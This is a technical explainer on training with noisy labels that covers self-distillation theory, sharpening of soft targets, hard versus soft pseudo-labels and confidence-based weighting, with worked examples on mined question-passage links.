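Another way to keep a model's corrections is self-distillation, which trains a student on the predictions of a teacher with the same architecture. It's odd that this helps, since the student has no more capacity than the teacher and gets no new data. The main theory of self-distillation with wrong labels dates from 2023 and 2024.

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, give the student the target

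ξ × teacher's prediction + (1 − ξ) × given label

The imitation weight ξ is 1 − λ in the blending formula from the previous section. Their first result concerns ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and penalises large coefficients. They assume that the true relation is linear and that the label errors have mean zero and equal variance, and are independent of the inputs and of each other.

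To see the effect with one coefficient, suppose the penalty halves the ordinary regression estimate. The teacher's coefficient is then half that estimate, and the coefficient of a student trained only on the teacher's predictions is a quarter of it. For any ξ, the student's coefficient is the teacher's times 1 − ξ/2. Suppose also that the true coefficient is 1 and that label noise gives the ordinary estimate a variance of 4. The expected squared error is the squared bias from shrinking the true coefficient plus the variance from the noise.

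| Imitation weight ξ | Share of estimate kept | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the teacher) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Imitating the teacher lowers the variance and raises the bias. In this example, the best weight is 1.2, and it exceeds 1 whenever the variance is above 3. A weight above 1 gives the original label a negative weight. If the label is 1, the teacher predicts 0.6 and the weight ξ is 1.5, the target is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the student moves away from the label. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning". In the table, it means the noise is heavy enough to justify shrinking the estimate further than full imitation does.

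With a single coefficient, a stronger penalty on the teacher would have the same effect. With several coefficients, distillation also changes their proportions. In a direction where the data are strong enough for the teacher to keep 91% of the estimate, a student with ξ = 1 keeps 83%, but where the teacher keeps 9%, the student keeps less than 1%. This helps when the true signal lies mostly in the well-supported directions. Das and Sanghavi prove that the best self-distillation can then beat the best penalty, and that in other cases it gives no improvement.

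*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) strengthens this result by proving that, for any data distribution, a student with the best ξ predicts strictly better than the teacher whenever a small change in the penalty would change the teacher's error. The best ξ can be negative, for instance when the penalty in the one-coefficient example is already too strong. The guarantee does not apply at the teacher's best penalty, so some of the apparent benefit of self-distillation may come from compensating for a poorly chosen penalty.

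Das and Sanghavi tested the idea on image classifiers, training only a final layer on top of a frozen pretrained network. On Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, imitation with ξ = 1 lowered accuracy by 0.04 points when the labels were clean, but raised it by 2.5, 6.1 and 8.5 points when 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels had random errors. At 50% noise, ξ = 1.5 increased the gain to 10.0 points. With a different pretrained network, the best ξ was about 3.5, which increased the gain from 2.0 to 5.9 points. On food photographs with errors among easily confused classes, one network did not benefit meaningfully from ξ above 1. The main experiments used the same penalty throughout, so they don't show whether tuning it better would have produced the same gains as distillation.

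For classification, Das and Sanghavi prove that a student with ξ = 1 can correct wrong labels within a band of noise rates. In one setting, the proved band runs from 37.8% to 44.4%. Inside it, the teacher still repeats the wrong labels, but its probabilities for these examples are close enough to one half that a second round tips them to the true class. Below the band the teacher needs no help, and above it the student fails as well. The proof assumes two classes of equal size, random flips and unlimited data. It also requires the features of the two classes to be at right angles, and any two examples of the same class to be equally similar. Its student becomes less confident about correctly labelled examples in exchange. (In a related model, *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) finds that the best teacher labels are more extreme than the model's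 own predictions, a point for the next section.)

### Self-distillation as averaging over neighbours

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, extend the theory to many classes and many rounds. Each new student learns only from the previous model's predictions. Under their assumptions, the prediction for a training example after t rounds of training, counting the teacher as the first, is

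aᵗ × own label + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × average label of its class + (1 − bᵗ) × uniform distribution

The numbers a and b lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the penalty, the amount of data and the similarity between examples. Because b is larger than a, the example's own label loses influence faster than the average label of similar examples.

Consider ten similar question-passage pairs, none of which is a match. The miner has marked three of them "match", and the other seven have the right label. Let a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, and suppose that genuine matches have the same error rate. The teacher gives a mislabelled pair a probability of "no match" of 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, so it repeats the error. Later rounds give:

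| Model | "No match", correctly labelled pair | "No match", mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| First student | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Third student | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Ninth student | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Nineteenth student | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The first student corrects the error. In general, a model assigns a mislabelled example its true class when the group's influence, bᵗ − aᵗ, times the true class's lead in the average exceeds aᵗ. The lead here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The teacher doesn't meet this condition, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 is less than 0.4, but the first student does, because 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 is more than 0.16.

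After many rounds, every prediction approaches the uniform distribution. In the exact formula the true class always stays slightly ahead, so the nineteenth student in the table is still right about all ten pairs. But in real data, small irregularities can easily outweigh a lead of a few percentage points. Using the same penalty in every round causes part of the problem. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) describes a newer result for ridge regression on data in which a few directions stand out. One round per direction can reach the lowest error available to a whole family of estimators, which is a reason to vary the penalty between rounds.

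Under very heavy noise, the true class's lead is so small that ordinary distillation needs many rounds, during which the signal fades. Jeong and Chung propose keeping the teacher's two most probable classes, giving each a probability of 0.5, and training one student on the result. If the true class is the most frequent label in its group, it is always among the teacher's top two. The other class is the given label if the example is mislabelled, or the class most often confused with the true one if the label is correct.

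With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the true class starts with 20% of its group's labels and each other class with 8.9%. After the replacement, the true class has 50% of the probability and no other class has more than about 15%. A mislabelled example's own target then gives equal probability to the true class and the wrong label, and the group average resolves the tie in favour of the true class. In theory, this corrects every error for which the majority condition holds. The method does not help with the question-passage links, because with two classes the top two are always "match" and "no match", so every target becomes 0.5.

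On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Jeong and Chung again trained only a final layer on frozen features. At 70% symmetric noise, the teacher reached 51.2% accuracy, the first student 52.9% and the top-two student 52.0%. At 85%, the teacher reached 35.3%, the best of three successive students 38.4% and the top-two student 42.2%. Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the third student, so these runs were too short to test the prediction that many rounds do harm.

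The theorems need strong assumptions. The features must be fixed, examples of the same true class must all be equally similar, and examples of different classes must all be less similar. Each class must be equally common among both the true and the given labels, and the probability of a labeling error must depend only on the true class. The formula also replaces the softmax with a linear approximation, and the correction theorems assume unlimited data. The similarity assumption is probably the most demanding, because it means the features already group the examples by true class before the student is trained.

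### Learning from an inaccurate teacher

The top-two method works because a teacher can be informative even when its first choice is wrong. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* (2023), Yuan, Shi and colleagues used teachers with less than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to train students that reached 90%.

They measure a teacher by its k most probable classes for each input. The unreliability degree is how often the true class is missing from this list. The ambiguity degree is how often a wrong class appears on it, for the wrong class that appears most often. They prove that if both numbers are positive and add up to less than 1 for some k, learning can succeed with enough data and a suitable training method.

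A teacher for ten classes might almost always rank the true class second, behind a wrong class that varies evenly. Its accuracy would be close to zero. But for k = 2, its unreliability would also be close to zero and its ambiguity about 1/9, so a student could learn that the true class is the one that keeps appearing in the top two. If the same wrong class came first for every picture of a bird, the ambiguity would be close to 1, and a student couldn't tell which of the two classes was right. Yuan and colleagues deliberately trained their teachers to be inaccurate but informative, whereas an ordinary teacher with 30% accuracy may well repeat the same wrong class in this way.

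Labels can also be averaged without a student model. Label propagation connects similar examples in a graph and moves each one's label towards those of its neighbours. *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2022) bounds the remaining error in two-class problems where labelling programs supply the starting labels and a few examples have known true labels. The bound is tighter if neighbours usually share a true class, the starting labels are accurate and the known examples are a few steps away in the graph. When the graph and the starting labels are about equally reliable, the bound favours staying closer to the starting labels.

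Other theory covers students that are more capable than their teachers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two effects that Lang and colleagues identified in 2024. In pseudo-label correction, a student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes. A student can also learn to handle inputs on which the teacher was not confident, even if training leaves those inputs out, which is called coverage expansion. Bai and colleagues report signs of both effects in a system that outlines cell nuclei in brain images.

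### When errors cluster

All of these corrections depend on right labels outnumbering wrong ones among the examples the model treats as similar. This is usually the case when errors are independent and the overall noise rate is low enough. It may not be when errors are instance-dependent, because similar inputs then tend to be mislabeled together.

Of the 4,600 pairs in the running example, 1,600 are wrong links and 3,000 are correctly labelled non-matches. If the errors are spread evenly, 65% of the labels in each group of similar pairs are right, and averaging can correct all 1,600 errors. But the errors could instead all fall in one of two kinds of pair that the model distinguishes. The first kind would be 2,600 pairs in which the passage contains the answer but is about a different subject, made up of all 1,600 wrong links and 1,000 non-matches. The second would be the other 2,000 pairs,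 all correctly labelled non-matches.

The overall noise rate is still 35%, but 62% of the labels in the first group are now "match". Averaging corrects none of that group's wrong "match" labels and overturns its 1,000 correct "non-match" labels, which raises the share of wrong answers among the 4,600 pairs from 35% to 57%. Further rounds of distillation cannot fix this, because they average the same labels again. An engineer who then looked for label errors by comparing the labels with the model's predictions would flag the 1,000 correct non-matches.

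## Why sharpen a target that was softened on purpose?

Sharpening moves a soft label part of the way back towards a hard one. A label may be soft because the example is ambiguous, or only because it is an average of several predictions that disagreed. Sharpening can correct the softness that comes from averaging, but it throws away information about real ambiguity.

### The formula

To sharpen a label, raise each probability to the power 1/T and divide by the total, so that the results sum to 1:

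sharpened pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The temperature T lies between 0 and 1. At T = 0.5, the formula squares each probability. For the label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). T = 1 leaves the label unchanged. Temperatures above 1 flatten the label, which is how Hinton and colleagues used temperature in distillation.

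With two classes, T = 0.5 squares the odds. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

| Original probability | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9998 | 1 |

### Why averages come out too flat

The technique has been used in semi-supervised learning, where only a few training examples have labels, since *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). *MixMatch* makes two versions of each unlabelled image by flipping and cropping it at random. It averages the model's predictions for the two, sharpens the average with T = 0.5 and uses the result as the training target. If the predictions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), their average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and sharpening raises the first class to 0.78.

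A flat target also teaches little. If the target is simply the model's own prediction, prediction minus target is zero and the model learns nothing. With a prediction of 0.6 and a sharpened target of 0.78, the gradient of the cross-entropy on that score is −0.18, so training makes the model more confident. (MixMatch uses squared error for its unlabelled images instead, because a badly wrong target then does less damage.)

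Earlier methods also encouraged models to make confident predictions. In 2005, Grandvalet and Bengio added a penalty for uncertain predictions on unlabelled data. Lee's 2013 pseudo-label method had a similar effect because it turned confident predictions into hard labels. These methods assume that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples, so a model that is unsure about a large group of similar images has probably put the boundary in the wrong place. *GraphMix* (2019) points out that sharpening needs no confidence cut-off, so it can use every unlabelled example.

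How much to sharpen an average depends on how much evidence the predictions share. Suppose two models start from even odds and each gives a match a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If they rely on independent evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The average is still 0.8, and sharpening it with T = 0.5 gives the same 0.94. But if both models rely on the same evidence, 0.8 was already right and the sharpened target is overconfident. Two crops of one photograph, classified by one network, share most of their evidence, so MixMatch's setting is hard to defend on calibration alone.

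MixMatch still worked well. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, its error rate was 11.1%, compared with 36.0% for the next best method. MixMatch also blends pairs of images and their labels, so sharpening can only be part of the reason.

Some methods for noisy labels have borrowed the sharpening step. *LaplaceConfidence* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) averages the predictions of two networks, sharpens the average and blends it with the given label. But under the paper's printed formula, the temperatures it reports don't sharpen anything. A temperature of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and 2 flattens 0.6 to 0.55. The code may define temperature the other way round. Either way, we can learn little from the paper's good results about how much to sharpen.

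### Sharpening cannot reverse an error

Raising two probabilities to the same power never changes which one is larger. If a model gives the wrong class 0.55 and the right class 0.45, sharpening with T = 0.5 gives about 0.60 and 0.40. If each student learns its target exactly and its sharpened predictions become the next student's target, the wrong class rises to 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96 over the next three rounds. A correct prediction of 0.55 would grow just as fast, so sharpening relies on the top class being right.

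Sharpening can also spoil a good confidence score. In the running example, a calibrated miner gives 2,000 links a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them are right. Sharpening raises their target to 0.69. A model that predicts 0.69 for all of these links has an average loss of 0.692 on the true labels, which is worse than the 0.673 from predicting 0.6 and hardly better than the 0.693 from predicting 0.5. For the 8,000 links with confidence 0.9, sharpening raises the target to 0.988 and the loss from 0.325 to 0.452.

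If 69% of the uncertain links had been right, the same step would have made their target correct. So an engineer needs some evidence that the miner's scores are too low before sharpening them.

### How much is lost with a hard pseudo-label?

As T approaches 0, the target becomes a hard pseudo-label. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata calculated how much this hurts a student. Their data consist of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, and each label has the same chance of being wrong. A linear classifier learns from these labels, and each later student learns only from the previous model's predictions, softened or hardened by a temperature setting.

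They derived a formula for the error when the numbers of points and dimensions are both very large, and used it to find the best penalty and temperature for each round. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the results agreed closely with simulations.

With clean labels there is nothing to correct, so any gain has to come from the extra information in the soft labels. With squared-error loss, this gain was always below 0.4%. Gains were larger with noisy labels, and in the cross-entropy version hard pseudo-labels provided most of them. Soft labels had a clear relative advantage when there was little noise or little data, but the total gain there was small. The search over temperatures includes hard labels as a limiting case, so in theory the best soft labels can never do worse than hard ones, but hard labels often did nearly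 as well.

With 40% of labels wrong and at least ten points per dimension, three tuned rounds brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on clean labels. Medium-sized datasets gained most, because the teacher is too inaccurate to correct much in small datasets and already does well in large ones.

But too many rounds can ruin the classifier. With one point per dimension, 30% wrong labels, a noise variance of 1.2 and very strong penalties, the formulas give an error of 37.7% before distillation, 35.9% after one round and 50% in the limit of infinitely many rounds. In this squared-error version, each round pulls the classifier towards the direction in which the points vary most, and with so little data that direction is mostly due to chance. Sharpening doesn't help, because the temperature only rescales the classifier. Takanami and colleagues recommend stopping after a few rounds.

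Another difficulty is that mined links usually have classes of unequal size. In the running example, 84% of the links are true matches. A strong penalty shrinks the classifier's feature weights but not its constant term, so later students tend to put most points in one class. Keeping the constant term from the first model reduced this problem considerably.

The theory held up fairly well on real images. Takanami and colleagues trained the final layer of a pretrained network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels wrong. With a moderate amount of data, one round of distillation improved performance by about 5%, and hard labels still gave a substantial gain. With plenty of data, or with clean labels, distillation made almost no difference. They chose the settings using the test images' error, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

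They also found that the best teacher's targets for a few of these images were consistently more extreme than the first model's own predictions. A few images are weak evidence, but the result makes sense at this noise level. If 40% of labels are wrong, a model that fits them perfectly gives even an unmistakable cat only a 0.6 probability of being a cat. That softness comes from errors in the labels rather than from the image, so removing some of it is reasonable.

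### Evidence for keeping labels soft

The softness is more valuable when it reflects information the student doesn't have. de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, built such data from 17 public datasets. They had a model assign a true label to every example, then hid some of the features. To make each soft label, they filled in the hidden features with 1,000 sets of plausible values and counted how often the model chose each class.

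They trained some ensembles (groups of classifiers that average their predictions) on the full soft labels and others on hard labels, which keep only the most probable class. They scored the ensembles mainly by AUC, which for two classes is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With undistorted labels, the best soft-label ensemble was significantly better than the best hard-label one for three of the four types of classifier, and about equal for the fourth. Discarding the least certain examples before training did not beat a plain hard-label ensemble in any setting.

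de Vries and Thierens then distorted the labels. Under four kinds of miscalibration, the soft-label ensembles still had the highest AUC throughout. Under random noise the result depended on how ambiguous the examples had been to begin with. Soft labels were better when there was a lot of ambiguity, and hard labels were as good or slightly better when there was little.

One of the distortions pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1, much as sharpening does. It generally made the soft-label ensembles worse, but when there was little ambiguity, a small amount brought their predictions closer to the true probabilities. It also helped a cruder method that draws one hard label at random from each soft label, presumably because the method then drew unlikely classes less often.

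They also used a dataset of 717 urine cultures, for which experts had judged whether the patient had an infection and said how sure they were. Models trained on soft labels predicted the experts' verdicts about as well as models trained on hard labels, and gave more accurate confidence estimates.

Comparisons of this kind can easily overstate the benefit of softness, because asking several people about an image often also changes its most popular label, and that alone can raise accuracy. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They collected about six judgements per image for ordinary handwritten digits and for deliberately ambiguous digits made by a model. The ambiguous digits already had soft labels from another model, and the human majority disagreed with that model's top class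 on about a third of them. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across three small networks.

| Test images | Change from using the human majority label | Further change from using human soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, people agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Ordinary digits, people disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous digits, people agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
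| Ambiguous digits, people disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Human soft labels helped in every case, even after the top class had been corrected. They also brought the networks' probabilities much closer to the spread of human answers on disputed images.

The model's soft labels were a poor substitute for human labels. On ambiguous digits that people disagreed about, the best network reached 56.3% accuracy with the model's soft labels, 60.7% with human hard labels and 65.1% with human soft labels. This test favours the human labels, because the correct answers came from the same annotation process. When Pavlovic and colleagues scored the networks against the model's labels instead, the network trained on those labels did best by a wide margin. Still, for matching human judgement, hard labels from people worked better than soft labels from this model. The test was narrow, since it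 used only digits and small networks.

### When a model's confidence keeps rising

Joo and Klabjan (2024) got worse results from soft predictions than from hard ones in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*. Their method adapts a trained classifier to a new kind of image, such as clip art instead of photographs, without any new labels. The training target mixes the model's current hard prediction with a record of its earlier predictions, leaving out those with below-average confidence. In tests on four pairs of image collections, a record of hard predictions gave better results than a record of soft ones at all five temperatures tried (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5).

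Joo and Klabjan suspect this is because a model grows more confident as it trains on its own predictions, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model first predicts "chair" three times with probability 0.6, and later "table" twice with probability 0.95. Averaging the soft predictions gives "chair" only 0.38, so the two late predictions outweigh the three early ones. Counting hard votes gives "chair" 0.6. Hard votes are therefore better if the early predictions were more accurate, as they often are when a model gradually memorises wrong labels.

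The record of hard votes is a soft label, since three votes out of five make 0.6. The experiment is therefore evidence against trusting the model's confidence in each prediction, but only weak evidence against soft targets in general. Joo and Klabjan prove that such a vote becomes reliable as the number of confident predictions grows, if the predictions are right more than half the time on average and their errors are independent. Successive versions of the same model are likely to share errors, so the independence assumption is doubtful.

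### Hard or soft for mined links?

The main difference between these cases is what the softness measures. Disagreement among annotators, or uncertainty about hidden features, tells the student something about the example that a hard label leaves out. A model's confidence may instead reflect the noise in its training labels or how long it has been training, and then hardening the prediction loses little. The purpose of the model matters as well. Hardening costs less if only the top class counts than if people will use the probabilities. (The same choice arises when a program grades the steps of a model's reasoning, which a later section covers.)

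Hardening the miner's own scores would be pointless for the mined links in the running example, because every link would become a certain "match" again. Hard pseudo-labels make sense only if they come from a model that has learned to make predictions that differ from the miner's labels. Suppose such a model gives the correct links a match probability of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.4. Hardening then corrects every error, while sharpening with T = 0.5 gives 0.84 and 0.31, which moves both groups toward the correct labels but keeps some uncertainty.

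If the wrong links are so alike that the model has learned the miner's mistake, it might give them 0.55 instead. Hardening would then turn them all back into certain matches. A soft target of 0.55 is also wrong, but it pulls the next model much less strongly towards the error.

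## How much should an uncertain link count?

Softening and sharpening set the target for a link, and the weight sets how much the link counts relative to the others. Giving uncertain links less weight reduces the influence of wrong labels, but it also reduces the influence of correct ones, and most of the uncertain links in the running example are correct.

### The effective noise rate

Let w be a link's weight and e the probability that its label is wrong. The effective noise rate is the share of the total weight that falls on wrong labels:

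effective noise rate = E[we] / E[w]

Here E means the average over all links. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[we] = E[w]E[e] + Cov(w, e). Dividing by E[w] gives

effective noise rate = E[e] + Cov(w, e) / E[w]

E[e] is the unweighted noise rate, so weighting helps exactly when the covariance is negative, meaning that errors are rarer among heavily weighted links. If weights and errors are unrelated, the noise rate stays the same.

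In the running example, weighting each link by its confidence c gives an average weight of 0.84 and a covariance of −0.0144. The noise rate falls by 0.0144/0.84, or 1.7 percentage points, from 16% to 14.3%.

A stronger rule is w = 2c − 1, which gives no weight to a link with confidence 0.5. If the miner is calibrated, this weight is the chance that the link is right minus the chance that it is wrong. The strongest rule drops the uncertain links.

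Weighting links unevenly increases the random error of their average. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this effect as the number of equally weighted links whose average would have the same random error.

| Weight | At 0.9 | At 0.6 | Effective noise rate | Effective sample size | Equivalent clean links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 16% | 10,000 | 4,624 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.3% | 9,800 | 5,000 |
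| 2c − 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 11.8% | about 8,890 | 5,200 |
| Drop the uncertain links | 1 | 0 | 10% | 8,000 | 5,120 |

The last column combines noise and sample size. In the error bound by Zhu and colleagues, a smaller lead for the true label has the same effect as fewer examples. With two classes, the lead is 1 minus twice the noise rate. Multiplying the squared lead by the effective sample size gives the number of clean links that would be equally useful by this measure. If errors are independent and the miner is calibrated, no other weights give a higher number than 2c − 1.

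But the differences are small. Dropping the uncertain links discards 1,200 correct ones and still does almost as well as the best rule, which improves on equal weights by only 12%. So the exact formula matters less than whether the confidence tracks the errors. (Dropping can do more harm when the uncertain links are rare or hard cases, as a later section explains.)

Weights can matter more when errors cluster, as in the earlier group of 1,600 wrong links and 1,000 similar but correct non-matches. Suppose half of the wrong links have confidence 0.9 and half have 0.6, and the non-matches keep a weight of 1. Weighting each link by its confidence c puts 1,200 units of weight on "match" and 1,000 on "no match", so the wrong label still has more weight. Weighting by 2c − 1 reduces the weight on "match" to 800, so the model can learn the right answer for all 2,600 pairs.

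### When confident links are worse

Suppose instead that 25% of the links with confidence 0.9 are wrong, but only 10% of those with confidence 0.6. This could happen if the miner gave high confidence to passages that repeat the question's words, and many of those passages were about something else. Without weighting, the noise rate is 22%. Weighting by confidence raises it to 22.9%, and weighting by 2c − 1 raises it to 24.1%. Dropping the uncertain links, which gave the lowest noise rate in the first table, now gives the highest, 25%.

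Weighting links by confidence can reduce noise even when the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose a miner gives 80% of its links a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.6, and 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. The miner is overconfident, but weighting by confidence still reduces the noise from 24% to 22.9%. Weighting only requires that links with higher scores are generally more likely to be right, while soft targets require the scores themselves to be accurate.

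An engineer can tell which confidence group has the higher error rate by hand-checking only 100 links from each, if the true rates are 10% and 40%. The standard error of the difference between the measured rates is then about 6 percentage points, well below the 30-point gap.

In *MAST*, Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) prove a special case of the covariance result. Their system finds animal sounds in field recordings by drawing boxes on a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time. It then trains on its own boxes, weighting each clip by the average confidence of its boxes. They show that if errors become less likely as confidence rises, weighting by confidence cannot raise the effective noise rate. The proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality: when two lists run in opposite orders, the average of their products is at most the product of their averages.

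That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A miner's links could be wrong slightly more often at 0.95 confidence than at 0.9, and weighting would still help if its links at 0.6 were wrong much more often. The proposition also doesn't establish that error rates fall as confidence rises, which is the hard part in practice.

The experiments in *MAST* don't settle the question, because none of them removes only the weighting. Two rounds of training on the system's own boxes raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.447 to 0.572 at a rainforest site absent from the labelled data. Each round ended with further training on expert labels. Without that step, one round of weighted training scored only 0.214, so the weighting didn't make up for the missing expert labels. The weights also don't account for sounds the detector missed, which have no box and therefore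 no confidence. A clip with one confident box can get a high weight even if the detector missed most of the calls in it.

### Thresholds

The simplest weighting rule is a threshold, which gives links above a chosen confidence a weight of 1 and the rest 0. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting trade-off between the quantity and quality of pseudo-labels. It defines quantity as the average weight and quality as the weighted share of correct labels, which is 1 minus the effective noise rate. In the running example, a threshold of 0.8 gives a quantity of 0.8 and a quality of 0.9.

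One example of the problem is a dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, with only four points labeled. A method with a high fixed threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. Another method, with lower thresholds that varied by class, used more of the correct ones, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong.

A threshold rule can also correct labels. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Burgert, Henkel and Demir, 2026) applies such a rule to aerial images that each carry several yes-or-no labels, such as whether the image shows water. The method keeps a label when the model's prediction roughly matches it, ignores it when the prediction is uncertain, and flips it when the model predicts the opposite with high confidence.

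To find out how much ignoring or flipping wrong labels can achieve, the researchers first gave the training program a list of them. When 40% of the "yes" labels were missing, ignoring the wrong labels raised mean average precision from 84.0% to 90.8%. When a similar number of "yes" labels were false, it rose from 86.4% to 92.0%. Flipping the wrong labels added a little more, but ignoring them recovered about 80% of the possible gain. Ignoring correct labels by mistake did moderate harm and flipping them did much more, which is a good reason to flip only the clearest errors.

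The best threshold depends on the noise, which an engineer often doesn't know. As more "yes" labels went missing, Burgert and colleagues had to lower the cut-off for ignoring a "no", so that training ignored more labels. On a large dataset with natural errors, their threshold rule alone raised mean average precision from 67.5% to 68.3%, and adding a penalty against memorisation brought it to 69.1%. These gains are much smaller than those with heavy artificial noise.

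### Smooth functions of confidence

A threshold of 0.8 treats links at 0.79 and 0.81 completely differently. The SoftMatch method replaces this jump with half of a bell curve. If μ is the average confidence and σ its standard deviation, the weight is

w = exp(−(c − μ)² / 2σ²) if c is below μ, and 1 otherwise

In the running example, μ is 0.84 and σ is 0.12, so the confident links get a weight of 1 and the uncertain ones 0.135. The effective noise rate is then 11.0% and the effective sample size about 8,510. Both fall between the results for 2c − 1 and for dropping the uncertain links.

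The method updates μ and σ during training, so the curve shifts toward higher confidence values as the model becomes more confident. The engineer doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the weights are relative, so a pseudo-label with above-average confidence gets full weight even if the model is unreliable on every example.

Chen and colleagues derive a minimum quantity of one half by assuming that half of the confidences lie above the average. This assumption can fail when a few very high confidences pull the average above most of the others.

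### The probability of being clean

An engineer can also infer weights from the losses. After a short period of training, correct labels usually have lower losses than wrong ones. A mixture model treats the losses as two overlapping bell curves and estimates the size, centre and width of each. The weight is then the probability that a link belongs to the low-loss curve:

w = (share × density of the low-loss curve) / (the same product added up over both curves)

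Suppose the low-loss curve contains 84% of the links and has a centre of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other curve has a centre of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A link labelled "match" to which the model gives a match probability of 0.50 has a loss of about 0.7 and gets a weight of 0.86. If the model gives it a probability of 0.37, the loss is about 1.0 and the weight is only 0.05. The weight can therefore drop almost as abruptly as it would at a threshold, but the data determine where the drop occurs.

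Albert, Arazo and colleagues, in *Is your noise correction noisy?*, fit two mixture models. The first identifies images that are probably mislabeled, and the network generates new labels for them. The second estimates how reliable each new label is, using the cross-entropy between that label and the network's prediction for the unaltered image. The cross-entropy is high when that prediction is uncertain, and a new label with high cross-entropy gets a weight close to 0.

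Their comparison separates the benefit of weighting from the benefit of correcting labels. The table gives test accuracy at 40% noise for CIFAR-100 with random errors and for a set of small web images.

| Training method | CIFAR-100 | Web images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.3% | 46.4% |
| Guessed labels, equal weights | 74.5% | 55.1% |
| Guessed labels, weighted | 75.6% | 55.7% |

Correction provided about nine-tenths of the gain. The weights added 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points, not far above the variation of up to about 0.6 points between repeated runs in the paper's other tests. They added 1.2 and 1.3 points when training also pulled images with the same label together, presumably because a wrong guess then also affects other images.

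In these tests the new loss identified correct guesses about as well as plain confidence did, so its main advantage is that it needs no hand-set threshold. Albert and colleagues also found that wrong guesses became harder to detect late in training, as the network fitted its own mistakes. Mislabelled images were much harder to find when the label errors came from web data than when they were random.

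### Weights learned from a small clean set

All these rules can fail if the model or miner assigns high confidence to its errors. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* warns that a confidently wrong target can receive a large weight and keep reinforcing the same mistake. A small set of hand-checked examples provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model or miner.

Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, tested this on a search task much like the running example. A keyword formula supplied plentiful labels for which of two documents better matched a query, and human judgements were available for only about 250 queries. Their method has three steps:

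1. A student network learns from the keyword labels.
2. A teacher learns from the human judgements alone, using the student's internal representation of the text. The teacher is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty Σ with every prediction. The uncertainty is larger for examples far from those with human labels.
3. The teacher labels all the data, and the student trains on these labels. The size of each training step is multiplied by exp(−βΣ).

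With β = 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 reduces the step to 90% of its full size, and an uncertainty of 2 reduces it to 14%. The method worked on document ranking and on sentence sentiment classification, where the plentiful labels came from a word list.

| Student's training | Ranking (average precision) | Sentiment (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels only | 0.270 | 0.672 |
| Automatic labels, then human labels | 0.281 | 0.708 |
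| Automatic labels, then teacher's labels with equal weights | 0.298 | 0.720 |
| Automatic labels, then teacher's labels weighted by confidence | 0.312 | 0.747 |

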